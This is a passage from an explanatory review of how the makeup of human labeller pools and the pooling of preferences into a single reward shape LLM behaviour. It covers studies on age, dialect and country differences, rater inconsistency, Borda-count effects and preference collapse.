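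*Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) describes a larger and more recent test, HUMAINE, which compared 28 models using judgments from 23,404 participants in the United States and Britain. Each participant sent the same messages to two unnamed models, then chose a winner or declared a tie. The researchers estimated the effects of age, ethnicity and politics separately, so that a preference common among young people, for instance, would not be mistaken for a preference of Democrats.

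Models' rankings varied most by age. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 places for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but fifth among those aged 55 and over. In Britain it came second in the younger group and tenth in the older one. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the overall winner, came first among older people in both countries.

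Ranks can exaggerate such differences. Many of the lower-ranked models were statistically indistinguishable, so a slight change in preferences could move one of them several places. Chance would also cause some movement, but the age groups were at least as large as the ethnic and political groups, so chance should not have affected them more. The larger shift for age is therefore probably real. The three authors work for Prolific, which supplied the participants and stands to gain if developers decide they need demographically balanced samples.

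HUMAINE provides little evidence on whether groups want different safeguards. Participants picked their own topics, mostly everyday ones, and declared a tie 65 percent of the time when asked which model was better on trust, ethics and safety, compared with 10 percent when asked for the overall winner.

### Judgments about fairness and everyday dilemmas

Moral questions might divide groups more sharply than chatbots do. Lerner, Ash and colleagues (2024), in *Whose Preferences?*, showed 1,000 online workers pairs of comments, often offensive, that differed only in the group they mentioned, such as Catholics in one and women in the other. The workers decided whether it would be unfair for a moderator to delete one comment and keep the other, and guessed what the average American would think. The researchers chose 1,500 pairs that had divided earlier labellers, and each worker judged 20 of them.

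The table compares the odds that people in two groups would accept unequal treatment of the comments. A figure below 1 means the group named first was less willing to accept it, and an asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

| Groups compared | Own opinion | Guess about the average American |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 38 or over / under 38 | 0.85* | 1.27* |
| Independents / Democrats | 0.81* | 0.68* |
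| Republicans / Democrats | 1.10 | 1.13* |
| High school / bachelor's degree | 0.79* | 0.72* |
| White / non-white | 0.94 | 0.91* |
| LGBTQ+ / not LGBTQ+ | 0.94 | 1.25* |
| Men / women | 1.01 | 0.97 |

These effects are modest. If half of the graduates accepted unequal treatment of a pair, an odds ratio of 0.79 would mean that 44 percent of people with only a high school education did. The direction of the age effect is uncertain because the paper's text and table contradict each other. Race and LGBTQ+ identity made a significant difference only to people's guesses about the average American. A developer who asked labellers what most people would find fair might therefore see group differences that barely exist in the labellers' own opinions.

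Lerner and colleagues also trained small models to predict these guesses, each on a single group's labels. A model did not generally do best on the group whose labels it was trained on. On a scale where random guessing scores 50, the model trained on younger workers' labels scored 62.9 at predicting older workers' labels, while the model trained on older workers' labels scored 59.1. But white workers' labels were easier to predict with a model trained on white workers' labels (66.5) than with one trained on non-white workers' labels (58.1). Recruiting more people from a group does not guarantee that a model will predict that group better, especially when the group's members disagree.

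Another study found very similar judgments across groups. For *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) wrote 2,262 short dilemmas, each with two possible actions. In one, a manager is as frightened of layoffs as the team is and has to decide whether to admit it. Ten people judged each dilemma. They came from a pool of 550 raters who lived mainly in the United States and Britain.

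The researchers then calculated how often each demographic group chose the action that expressed a given trait, such as empathy. Women chose the empathetic action 41 percent of the time and men 43 percent. Americans and English people both chose it 42 percent of the time. Leaving aside groups with only a few dozen ratings, the largest difference was again by age. People aged 18 to 34 chose the empathetic action 47 percent of the time and people aged 45 to 54 chose it 41 percent of the time.

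However, these figures are averages over hundreds of dilemmas, so they can hide disagreement about individual cases. If men chose empathy towards colleagues and women chose it towards relatives, both groups could average 42 percent while disagreeing about nearly every case. The odds ratios in the fairness study have the same weakness because they are also averages, over 1,500 pairs. The two studies show that no large group is much more empathetic or much more tolerant of unequal treatment in general, but groups might still disagree sharply about particular questions.

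The dilemmas often divided the raters, but the models rarely reflected that division. When the raters split about evenly, a typical model still recommended the same action more than 90 percent of the time. Ten models from different families agreed with one another at least 83 percent of the time, so a user could not easily get a second opinion by switching chatbots. Choosing labellers to match the public would not by itself make models reflect disagreement, because a representative pool can be just as divided as the public.

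### How unreliable answers distort group differences

All these comparisons assume that labellers' answers reflect their actual views. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) question this in *Position*. They searched PRISM for cases where one person had rated nearly identical exchanges more than once. In about a fifth of these cases, the two ratings differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One participant rated the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

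They found similar problems in PluriHarms, a set of ratings in which 100 people scored the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. When two prompts had the same meaning but different wording, the same rater's scores differed by more than 30 points about 17 percent of the time. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version.

The more inconsistent half of the raters also scored prompts about 13 points less harmful on average than the more consistent half. Removing highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6 percent of prompts. A developer's rule for dropping unreliable raters can therefore change what a model learns to refuse, perhaps by more than the demographic differences described above do.

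The flipped labels are not necessarily better. Someone who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so strict raters might look more reliable just because of how the scale works. Removing raters at random would also flip some close verdicts, though it should not push them in one direction. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether a reward model trained on the filtered ratings would work better.

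Unreliable answers can hide real differences between groups. Suppose that 70 percent of one group and 30 percent of another prefer the first of two answers. If half the people in each group respond at random, a survey will show 60 percent and 40 percent, and the gap will look half its true size. The similar averages in the dilemma study could partly reflect this, although its raters agreed strongly on many dilemmas, which would not happen if they were all answering at random.

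Unreliable answers can also make groups with the same preferences appear to differ. Suppose that 80 percent of each group prefer the same one of two answers, but a tenth of the first group and half of the second respond at random. In a survey, 77 percent of the first group and 65 percent of the second would appear to prefer it. This probably did not happen in PluriHarms, where demographic traits explained almost none of the variation in how consistent raters were, although with only 100 raters the researchers could not rule out small effects.

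People can also answer consistently but understand the question differently. One labeller may take "helpful" to mean informative and another comforting. If older people lean towards one meaning and younger people towards the other, their ratings will differ even if they want the same things from a chatbot. Asking the same question twice can't reveal this, because each person will give the same answer both times. A developer would have to ask people what they meant by "helpful", or ask narrower questions instead.

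Developers who screen out careless labellers by checking whether they agree with the majority or with company staff may also screen out some of the people whose views the pool most lacks. Checking whether each labeller's own answers are consistent is safer for minorities, because a labeller with unusual views can still pass.

### Extension, evidence and authority

Whether labellers should resemble the public depends on what the developer wants from them. Coyne describes three possible roles, which he calls extension, evidence and authority.

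In the **extension** model, labellers apply the designers' views to the many answers that the designers have no time to judge. OpenAI's researchers described InstructGPT this way, writing that they were aligning it to their own preferences. The best labeller is whoever most reliably predicts what the designers would say. Labellers don't need to represent the public, and a pool that mirrored the public would do the job worse wherever the public disagreed with the designers.

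The best argument for extension is that it keeps responsibility with the company, because a company that openly sets its model's behaviour can't blame its labellers when the model causes harm. Companies also have a legitimate interest in how their products sound, and they hardly need a random sample of the public to decide whether a chatbot should be chatty or formal. The objection is that a few employees then decide contested questions for everyone who uses the product.

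In the **evidence** model, labellers give the designers new information. Coyne places Anthropic's early work here, because the company let its workers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves and did not select them for agreement. The case for this model draws on a result by the eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet. If 11 people each have a 60 percent chance of being right about a factual question, their majority is right about 75 percent of the time. With 101 people, that rises to about 98 percent.

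This calculation assumes that people make mistakes independently, but people with similar lives often miss the same things. A wheelchair user is more likely than other labellers to notice that a suggested walking route includes stairs. If one person in a hundred used a wheelchair, a pool of 40 that matched the population would probably include none. For evidence about facts and harms, a developer therefore needs a wide range of people (coverage) more than the right proportions. Proportions do matter when the developer wants to know what the public thinks, such as which words most people find offensive, because the labellers' answers are then used to estimate public opinion.

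In the **authority** model, the labellers' verdict counts because of who they are, whether or not they are likely to be right. Coyne compares such a pool to a small legislature. Leaving a group out is unfair in itself because it denies its members a say, even if they would have voted like everyone else. This model is most persuasive for questions that facts can't settle and on which reasonable people keep disagreeing. Someone has to decide these questions, and a random sample of the public has a better claim to do so than a company's staff or people who happened to sign up for Upwork.

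The early labeller pools could not claim to represent the public. A pool that could would have to be fairly large, since groups of 10 often chose badly in the experiment by Kirk and colleagues. If a chatbot has users in nearly every country, it is also not obvious which public the pool should represent.

The same pool of labellers cannot serve both as an extension of a company's staff and as an authority that decides for the public. If the company removes labellers who disagree with its staff, the remaining labellers' judgments no longer represent the public's. Coyne warns that the company could still present them as the public's verdict, and so appear to share the blame for decisions it made itself.

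### A medicine dose and an election

The right pool of labellers depends heavily on the question. Suppose a parent asks how much of a common painkiller a small child can take. The extension model is of little use here, because the designers are unlikely to know more about doses than their labellers do. If the designers tell labellers to prefer the medically correct answer, they need people who can recognise it, which amounts to the evidence model. The authority model does not fit either, because a vote cannot change which dose is safe.

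For a question about children's medicine, feedback is useful as evidence of which answer is correct, so the developer should hire pharmacists or children's nurses, even though they are not representative of the public. Some variety is still useful, because pharmacists from one country may not know that shops elsewhere sell the same medicine at a different strength, and parents may notice that an answer in millilitres doesn't help someone who has only a kitchen spoon.

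If a user asks who won the 2020 US presidential election, a developer doesn't need labellers to establish that Joe Biden did. But people disagree about whether a chatbot should answer such questions or stay out of politics. Under the extension model, the company would decide this alone, and its critics would at least know whom to hold responsible. Under the evidence model, labellers could report how people would react to an answer or a refusal, but their reports would not settle which response was right.

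Coyne recommends the authority model for this case because refusing to answer political questions affects public debate and therefore calls for democratic input. But a majority might vote for refusal and withhold a true answer from everyone who wanted it. A developer could limit that risk by letting the pool decide which kinds of political question the chatbot should decline, while basing the answers themselves on evidence. It would also have to decide whether the pool should include only American voters or also people in other countries who ask about American elections.

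In practice, labellers often judge accuracy, tone and political caution at once. OpenAI told its InstructGPT labellers to make sure answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", without saying whether to apply their own standards, the company's or the public's. Coyne recommends separate groups of labellers, with separate instructions, for different kinds of question, which would cost more. The developer would then have to decide how much weight to give each group's judgments when, for instance, the experts consider an answer accurate and the public considers it offensive.

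## What happens to minority preferences when judgments are pooled into one reward?

Preference training usually combines all the labellers' judgments into one reward. Even if the labellers match the public exactly, the resulting model can fail to reflect the preferences of a fifth of them. The minority can lose influence when the developer combines the judgments, and again when it trains the model on that reward.

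*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who writes, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would like the chatbot to affirm their faith, and others would prefer a secular reply. Suppose that 80 percent of labellers each choose the secular answer (A) nine times in ten, while the other 20 percent each choose it one time in ten and otherwise choose the religious answer (B).

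### From choices to a reward

Across all the labellers, the share of choices that go to A is

0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74

The usual formula for predicting labellers' choices from rewards is called the Bradley-Terry model, and it also works in reverse. If p is the share of choices that go to A, the formula gives

r(A) − r(B) = ln(p / (1 − p))

With p at 0.74, the difference is 1.05. A split of 90 to 10 gives 2.20.

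The reward model would learn the same reward gap of 1.05 if there were no groups and every labeller chose A 74 percent of the time. Nobody would feel strongly about the choice then, whereas in the example a fifth of the labellers clearly want B. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a review, cites a proof that comparisons between two answers can't reveal which hidden types of labeller made them. Identifying those types would take rankings of at least three answers.

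Developers who skip the reward model and use DPO have the same problem. As *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out, DPO still fits one set of reward differences to everyone's choices and contains no theory of whose preferences should count.

### From a reward to answers

The developer then trains the language model to earn a high reward without moving too far from the starting model. The usual aim is to maximise

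average reward − β × D

D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of ln(new model's probability / starting model's probability) over the new model's answers. The number β sets the strength of the penalty for diverging from the starting model.

At the best balance, moving a little probability from A to B makes no difference to the total. This means that r(A) − β ln(new probability of A / old probability of A) has to equal the same expression for B. Rearranging gives

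odds of A after training = odds of A before training × e^((r(A) − r(B)) / β)

where the odds of A are its probability divided by B's. In the example, e^1.05 is about 2.85, which is simply 0.74 divided by 0.26. If the starting model gives the two answers equally often, the trained model gives A 74 percent of the time at β = 1. At β = 0.2, the odds are 2.85 to the fifth power, or about 187 to 1, and the model gives A 99.5 percent of the time.

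Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, call the extreme case "preference collapse". With no penalty, a majority of 51 to 49 is enough for the model to give A every time. With a moderate penalty (β = 0.2), the same majority raises A's share only from 50 to 55 percent, but with a weak one (β = 0.01), A's share rises to 98 percent.

The result also depends on the starting model. If that model gives the secular answer 90 percent of the time, training at β = 1 raises the figure to 96 percent, above the labellers' 74 percent. If it gives the secular answer only 10 percent of the time, the same training raises the figure to 24 percent. The trained model therefore reproduces the labellers' shares only when β is 1 and the starting model is evenly balanced.

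Real starting models may be far from balanced. Xiao and colleagues had Meta's Llama 2 7B write two answers to each prompt and compared how likely it was to produce each one. One answer was often vastly more likely than the other, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. However, these probabilities were for exact wordings, and they generally fall as an answer gets longer. A model could express a religious view often even if each of the thousands of ways it might word that view were very unlikely.

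Pooling probably only partly explains why chatbots give one-sided answers. In the study by Taubenfeld and colleagues, models nearly always recommended the same action even on dilemmas that split people evenly. With an even split, both actions earn the same reward, so pooling alone would not change how often the starting model recommends each one. The starting models may have been one-sided already, or the developers' own labellers may have been less divided than the people in the study.

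### Majority votes

A developer who has several judgments of the same pair of answers can keep them all or record only the majority's choice. If three random labellers vote on each pair in the example, the recorded share for A rises from 74 to 83 percent, and with five labellers it rises to 89 percent. If the developer keeps only the pairs on which all three labellers agree, the share rises to 96 percent, but the developer discards 58 percent of the pairs.

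The same arithmetic makes majority voting useful for questions of fact, but here it removes preferences rather than mistakes.

The table shows the effect on users in the example, assuming the model starts out evenly balanced. The last three columns give the chance that the model's answer is the one a person would have chosen.

| Judgments used | β | Model gives A | Majority group | Minority group | Everyone |
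|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All choices | 1 | 74% | 69% | 31% | 62% |
| Majority of three | 1 | 83% | 77% | 23% | 66% |
| Unanimous threes only | 1 | 96% | 87% | 13% | 72% |
| All choices | 0.2 | 99.5% | 90% | 10% | 74% |

The methods that serve the minority worst have the best average results. A developer who wants to please as many people as possible has a good reason to train the model strongly towards the majority's answer, because a model that reproduces the labellers' shares picks answers at random in those proportions and often gives people one they don't want. In the first row, even the majority group gets an unwanted answer 31 percent of the time.

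Picking one winner also loses information about which other answers people would accept. In *Hidden Consensus* (2026), Chua, Lee and colleagues asked 20 Malaysians to mark each of three answers to a prompt as acceptable or not, with three people judging each prompt. They give the example of Malaysia's independence, which can be dated to 1957, when Malaya became independent, or to 1963, when Malaya joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia. For 79 percent of the 107 prompts, a majority accepted at least two of the answers, so keeping only the most popular answer would have discarded at least one other that most of its judges accepted.

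The researchers connect this to Malaysia's cultural diversity, but the 79 percent figure is weak evidence for that. Participants accepted 65 percent of the answers they saw. If they had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80 percent of prompts would have had two or more answers with majority support. The figure mostly reflects how lenient the participants were, although it also shows how much choosing a single winning answer can leave out.

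### Strong preferences and irrelevant answers

Comparisons record which answer a person prefers but not how much it matters to them. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives the example of a chatbot that advises American students on applying to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help students from low-income families pay for college. If 80 percent of users choose answers that leave the grants out, the chatbot learns to leave them out.

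Suppose mentioning the grants makes an answer 1 point less useful to a well-off student and 50 points more useful to a poorer one. Mentioning them then raises average usefulness by 9.2 points (0.2 × 50 − 0.8 × 1), yet the answer that does so loses the comparison by four to one. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can reliably recover average usefulness from comparisons alone when the people making them differ in hidden ways.

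A developer could instead ask people how strongly they feel, or estimate it from how quickly they choose, as *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) proposes. But giving more weight to strong preferences could mean catering to the people with the most extreme ones, which Siththaranjan and colleagues warn could be dangerous.

They proved that when there are more than two answers, pooled comparisons rank them by a voting rule called the Borda count. An answer's Borda count is essentially its average chance of being preferred to each of the others. The proof assumes unlimited data in which labellers compare every pair equally often, so the result only approximates real training.

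Under the Borda count, the winner can depend on a reply that no labeller ranks first. Suppose labellers compare three replies to the grieving user: a secular one, one that briefly mentions faith, and a sermon. The secular group, now 60 percent of labellers, ranks them in that order. The religious group, the other 40 percent, ranks the brief mention first, the sermon second and the secular reply last.

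| Reply | Beats secular | Beats brief mention | Beats sermon | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secular | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Brief mention of faith | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Sermon | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The brief mention wins, although 60 percent of labellers prefer the secular reply to it. If the developer had left out the sermon, the secular reply would have won. Whoever chooses which answers to compare can therefore change the result without changing any labeller's preferences. No labeller holds the pooled ranking (brief mention, secular reply, sermon). *AllotNet* (2026) warns that, in judgments about humanitarian aid, one reward fitted to many cultures could likewise return a rule that none of them holds.

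In this case pooling helps the minority, because comparisons with the sermon raise the brief mention's average. The secular group could prevent this by claiming to prefer the sermon to the brief mention, which would cut the brief mention's average to 40 percent. Labellers would have to understand the system and coordinate to do this, and Siththaranjan and colleagues show only that they have an incentive to try. Developers could also change how they fit the reward. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) describes a way to reweight the comparisons so that the reward follows the majority's choice between each pair where possible. This would make the secular reply win again, so the method protects majorities from quirks of the Borda count but does not help minorities.

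Pooling does harm mainly where people disagree. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) includes a proof that if every group prefers one option to another, the pooled reward ranks those two correctly. In the example, everyone prefers the brief mention to the sermon, so the pooled reward ranks the brief mention higher.

Pooling judgments into one reward may poorly serve more people than the word "minority" suggests. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) points out that someone can be in the minority on formality, level of detail and style all at once. If each minority were a fifth of users and the three preferences were unrelated, 49 percent of users would be in at least one minority. Only one user in 125 would be in all three, and the model would suit that user in none of these respects.

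### Why hidden groups lose most

A reward model can learn a different standard for each group if it can tell the groups apart by their prompts. Suppose everyone in the religious group writes in Portuguese and everyone in the secular group in English, and labellers from each group judge the prompts in their own language. The reward model can then learn to score A 2.20 higher than B after an English prompt and 2.20 lower after a Portuguese one. At β = 0.2, the answer each group gets matches what its members would have chosen about 90 percent of the time. When both groups write in English, the match for the minority is 10 percent.

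The two cases have the same labellers with the same preferences, and differ only in whether the prompt reveals the group. In practice, the reward model would also need enough comparisons in Portuguese, or it might judge Portuguese answers by what it had learned from the English comparisons. If English speakers judged the Portuguese answers through a translation service, the model would learn the English speakers' standard for both languages.

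A developer who records each labeller's religion during training still won't know the religion of a user who opens a new chat and mentions a bereavement. Even with a perfect reward model for each group, the developer wouldn't know which one to use. Some methods, such as MaxMin-RLHF, instead train one model to do as well as possible for the worst-served group, but Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, found that this worked poorly when the minority supplied less than about 20 percent of the data.

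Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the effect of a hidden standard on real data from Anthropic. Labellers had picked the more helpful answer in half of the comparisons and the less harmful one in the other half. The researchers trained one reward model on each half and one on the combined data, which didn't include the standard used for each comparison. They then tested the models on pairs of answers to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer.

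The model trained on helpfulness scored the harmful answer higher 52 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the model trained on harmlessness and 25 percent for the combined model. On ordinary prompts, the combined model picked the helpful answer 68 percent of the time, almost as often as the helpfulness model (73 percent). It had learned a mixture of the two sets of instructions that followed neither. The hidden difference was between sets of instructions rather than groups of people, but a reward model can't distinguish the two.

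### An experiment with American and German raters

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained models on real ratings to see how much these choices matter. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, each of whom rated five answers for toxicity, emotional awareness, helpfulness and two other qualities. About three people rated each of the 1,761 answers on a five-point scale, and their ratings differed in 85 percent of cases. The researchers then used DPO to train seven open models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on different versions of these ratings.

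In one experiment, researchers trained separate models on different groups' ratings, using the same number of ratings from each group. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower for toxicity, on a scale from 0 to 1, than models trained on men's. Models trained on liberals' ratings gave emotionally aware answers 4.9 percentage points more often than those trained on conservatives' ratings, and models trained on white people's ratings gave them 4.6 points more often than those trained on Black people's.

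An AI judge, GPT-4o-mini, scored these models, so it is hard to say which are better. If conservatives define emotional awareness differently from how the judge scores it, a model that fit their definition perfectly would still score low. The experiment is good evidence that it matters whose ratings a model is trained on, but it doesn't establish that any group's ratings produce a better model for that group.

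Raters within the same group also often disagreed about toxicity. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, ranged from 0.33 among conservatives to 0.44 among Black raters. A separate model for each group would therefore still pool many conflicting judgments.

The researchers also compared five ways of handling disagreement about toxicity. The table shows how much each one changed the models' average toxicity compared with no training.

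| Ratings used for training | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| All ratings | −0.242 |
| Average rating | −0.229 |
| Majority rating | −0.158 |
| One rater's rating | −0.146 |
| Unanimous ratings only | −0.039 |

Keeping all the ratings reduced toxicity about 53 percent more than using the majority vote. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement contains useful information, but part of the effect could come from the amount of data. Keeping all the ratings gives roughly three per answer, while a majority vote gives one and requiring unanimity discards most answers.

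The result for averages is more persuasive, because averaging also reduces the ratings to one per answer, yet it did much better than majority voting. A strong objection can change the average without changing the majority rating. If two people disagree that an answer is toxic (2 on the scale) and a third strongly agrees (5), the majority rating is 2 but the average is 3. Majority voting was barely better than using one person's rating, perhaps because three people using a five-point scale often give three different ratings. When that happened, the researchers picked one of the three at random.

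These results don't directly show that minorities fare better when a developer keeps their ratings, because the experiment measured toxicity by one judge's standard and didn't test whether people with unusual views liked the resulting models. If the minority on some question were unusually tolerant of insults, keeping its ratings might well make a model more toxic.

Training also reduced toxicity less when the rating scale was coarser. Toxicity fell by 0.242 with the five-point scale, 0.225 with three points and 0.198 with two. The researchers made the shorter scales by merging the original ratings. They also dropped neutral ratings from the two-point version, so it had less data as well as less detail. People might also have answered differently if they had seen only two options.

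Technical choices had larger effects than the choice of whose ratings to train on. Toxicity differed by 0.035 between the models trained on women's and men's ratings, but by 0.203 between the best and worst ways of handling disagreement. When the researchers trained models to reduce toxicity and improve emotional awareness together, DPO cut toxicity by 0.159, while GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, cut it by only 0.020.

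These findings come from a narrow set of prompts about gender, many of them from collections designed to provoke offensive answers. One model without safety training wrote all the answers, sometimes after being told to reply as, for example, someone who believes in patriarchy. Using the same material for everyone made the groups easier to compare, but disagreements about insults to women may not resemble disagreements about grief, politics or answer length.

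### Preferences that no answer meets

The calculations above assume that labellers can choose between a secular and a religious answer. In practice, a language model usually writes the candidate answers, and if all of them are secular, religious labellers can only pick the one they dislike least.

Zhang and colleagues, most of whom work at Meta, investigated how often this happens. The polling company YouGov surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each participant saw 20 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel tips or help with writing, and chose among four answers to each. One answer was a model's default reply, and the researchers selected the other three to include two opposite values and a balance between them.

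The researchers focused on two contrasts from the World Values Survey, a long-running international study. One is between secular and traditional values, and the other is between self-expression and "survival" values, which emphasise economic and physical security. In every country, people's choices were spread widely around the middle. The researchers also had 21 models answer the same prompts freely and used an AI judge to classify the answers. In English, nearly all the models' scores fell in the secular and self-expressive corner, a range that included only 41 percent of people's scores. The models leaned the same way in French, Italian and Portuguese, but less strongly, and some gave more traditional answers in Hindi.

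The survey probably exaggerates how much people vary. Only 70 percent of the prompts involved these two contrasts, so each person's position on a contrast depends on perhaps seven choices, and someone who chose at random could easily end up some distance from the middle. Each model's score was an average over all the relevant prompts, so chance affects it less. People also chose from answers selected to be far apart, while the models wrote their own. But none of this would explain why the models are in one corner while people are centred on the middle.

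The usual way to get several candidate answers is to have a model respond to the same prompt repeatedly, with some randomness in its word choice. This changes the wording more than the values. On average, only 15 percent of sets of four answers included one that reflected traditional values, and 30 percent included one that reflected survival values. Increasing the randomness did not reliably help.

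Zhang and colleagues then tested whether models could learn an unusual preference from such answers. They took the prompts from PRISM, the dataset by Kirk and colleagues, and replaced the human labellers with an AI judge that always chose the answer closest to a given value, such as traditional values. They trained two Llama models on these choices using several methods, including supervised fine-tuning and DPO. The same judge compared the trained models' answers with the original models'.

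Training hardly improved how well the models expressed the chosen value, even when the candidate answers were PRISM's originals, which came from 21 different models. In effect, every labeller in this test wanted the same thing, so no majority could outvote them, and changing who the labellers were would not have helped.

Asking a single model to write four answers at once that represented diverse values did help. The researchers call this negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of answer makes another of that kind less likely. The share of sets of four with a traditional answer rose from 15 to 60 percent, and the share with a survival-oriented one rose from 30 to 53 percent. After the models were fine-tuned on these sets, the judge preferred them to the originals about 70 to 90 percent of the time, compared with roughly half the time before.

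The AI judge agreed with people's labels on 86 percent of test comparisons for secular and traditional values and 78 percent for the other contrast. It judged all the datasets, so its mistakes are unlikely to explain such a large difference between them. A bigger limitation is that what counts as diverse depends on the model writing the answers, which may produce a caricature of a traditional reply or omit a view that was rare in its pretraining corpus. Even with the new method, 40 percent of the sets had no traditional answer.

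The researchers used this method to build a public dataset called Community Alignment, with 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 paid labellers in the same five countries. Two-thirds of the comparisons are not in English. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so other researchers can see how people's opinions differ on the same prompt.

More varied answers let a minority express its preferences, but those preferences can still be lost when a developer pools all the judgments into one reward. If labellers chose between a secular and a religious reply to the grieving user, and picked the secular one 74 percent of the time, training on a single reward with a small penalty would lead the model to give the secular reply almost every time.

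## Does post-training widen the gaps between dialects, languages and countries?

Preference training can amplify a majority's tastes, but that alone does not show that post-training makes real models more unequal. Researchers test this by comparing a pretrained model with later versions of the same model. Post-training usually makes a model much more useful to everyone, so a gap can widen even when every group benefits.

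In these comparisons, post-training widened gaps between English dialects and moved models' opinions towards American ones. Its effect on the gaps between languages is less clear, and depends on which languages the training examples include and how researchers measure the gap.

### A word-guessing game in three kinds of English

Ryan, Held and Yang (2024), in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, tested models on English dialects, other languages and opinions from several countries, both before and after post-training. They studied two pretrained models, Meta's Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, and seven post-trained models built on them. Three of the seven had supervised fine-tuning but no preference training, so the researchers could often tell which stage had caused a change.

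The dialect comparison used transcripts of a game in which one player gives hints and another guesses a secret word. The players spoke American, Indian or Nigerian English. The model read each transcript up to just before the correct guess and had to supply the word. In one American game, the hints described the head of a company whose phones carry a picture of a bitten fruit.

The pretrained models were correct about 5 percent (Llama) or 8 percent (Mistral) of the time, and their accuracy differed by only about 1 percentage point between dialects. Supervised fine-tuning raised accuracy in all three dialects, but by very different amounts. The table gives the gains in percentage points for two models built on Mistral.

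| Model after supervised fine-tuning | American | Nigerian | Indian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral SFT | +29.3 | +20.3 | +15.2 |
| OpenChat 3.5 | +36.3 | +27.9 | +20.3 |

After post-training, the gap between dialects was as large as 17.1 points. Preference training had much less effect than supervised fine-tuning. It significantly improved one model's guesses for American English but made no significant difference to another's.

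The models had still become more accurate for speakers of Indian English. It is also unclear whether post-training created the gap or revealed an existing one. A model that gets 8 percent of the words right can't be much worse at one dialect than another. The prompt explained the game but included no worked example, and a pretrained model might fail just because it doesn't follow instructions well. Fine-tuning may have taught the models to play the game, which then revealed how much better they already understood American English.

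The games themselves also differed. Each transcript records a separate conversation, so some of the gap could come from harder words or vaguer hints.

Later work supports the finding that supervised fine-tuning matters more than preference training. *DiaLLM* (2026) describes attempts to adapt open models to several English dialects. Most of the improvement came from supervised fine-tuning. The preference and reinforcement learning methods that followed produced mostly small, inconsistent changes.

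*How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?* (2026) compares how well models predict British and American English before and after post-training, a test that doesn't require them to follow instructions. In all five model families tested, the disadvantage for British English was larger after post-training. The pretrained models could already do this task, so an inability to do it can't have hidden an earlier gap, as it might have in the word game. But developers post-trained the families differently, so the comparison can't identify which post-training step was responsible.

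### The dialect of the reply

Post-training also affects which kind of English a model writes. In *Answering in the User's Variety*, Kou, Li and colleagues (2026) asked whether a chatbot adapts its replies to the user's dialect, and whether training favours some dialects over others. They used 287 requests, each written with the same content in Standard American English and several other varieties. In the African American English version of one request, the user's boss says that "the budget been canceled this month", while the standard version has "has been".

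The researchers counted dialect features in the replies, leaving out words copied from the request. Their score is 0 if a model replies to both versions of a request in the same kind of English, and 1 if the replies differ as much as the requests do.

One study followed ten series of open models through each stage of training. In one of them, OLMo-2-7B, the score for British spelling fell from 0.17 in the pretrained model to 0.12 after supervised fine-tuning and 0.06 after DPO. The score for African American English was only 0.02 before post-training and close to zero afterwards. The model could still write the dialect on request, using its features at 57 percent of the rate found in authentic text.

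Post-training therefore moved replies to almost everyone towards standard English, which seems to treat all dialects alike. To look for differences that might not be visible in the replies, the researchers took pairs of replies with identical content, one in standard English and one in the user's variety. They calculated how much DPO had changed the probability of each reply, adjusting for its probability beforehand.

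In all ten series, DPO favoured replies that matched British and Australian spelling over replies that matched African American English or Singlish, the colloquial English of Singapore. The average advantage was 0.020 per token on a natural logarithmic scale, which compounds to a factor of about seven over a reply of 100 tokens.

This evidence is weaker than ten results out of ten would suggest. Kou and colleagues had preregistered a different analysis, which gave a statistically clear result in only two of the ten series. The comparison also sets changes in spelling mainly against changes in grammar and vocabulary, so the result may reflect training that favours small spelling changes whatever the dialect's social standing.

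Dialect was rare in the preference data. Software detected dialect features in 0.81 percent of the prompts used for OLMo-2-7B and 0.64 percent of those used for another model, Tülu 3. To test whether more dialect would change the replies, the researchers repeated DPO on a small model and added comparisons in which the preferred reply was in African American English or Singlish.

Adding as many as 20,000 of these, or 14 percent of the total, had no detectable effect on dialect features that were missing from the added replies. Adding 60,000, a third of the total, raised the score for those features by an average of 0.04, but the model then also used dialect features when replying to people who had written in standard English. A developer who included dialect in proportion to its use would probably see little change in how the model writes.

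People who write in a dialect may not want a chatbot to imitate them, so it is debatable whether a mismatch between their dialect and the model's matters. Such a mismatch is at most a preference gap, whereas the word game measured a quality gap, since every player wants the model to guess the right word.

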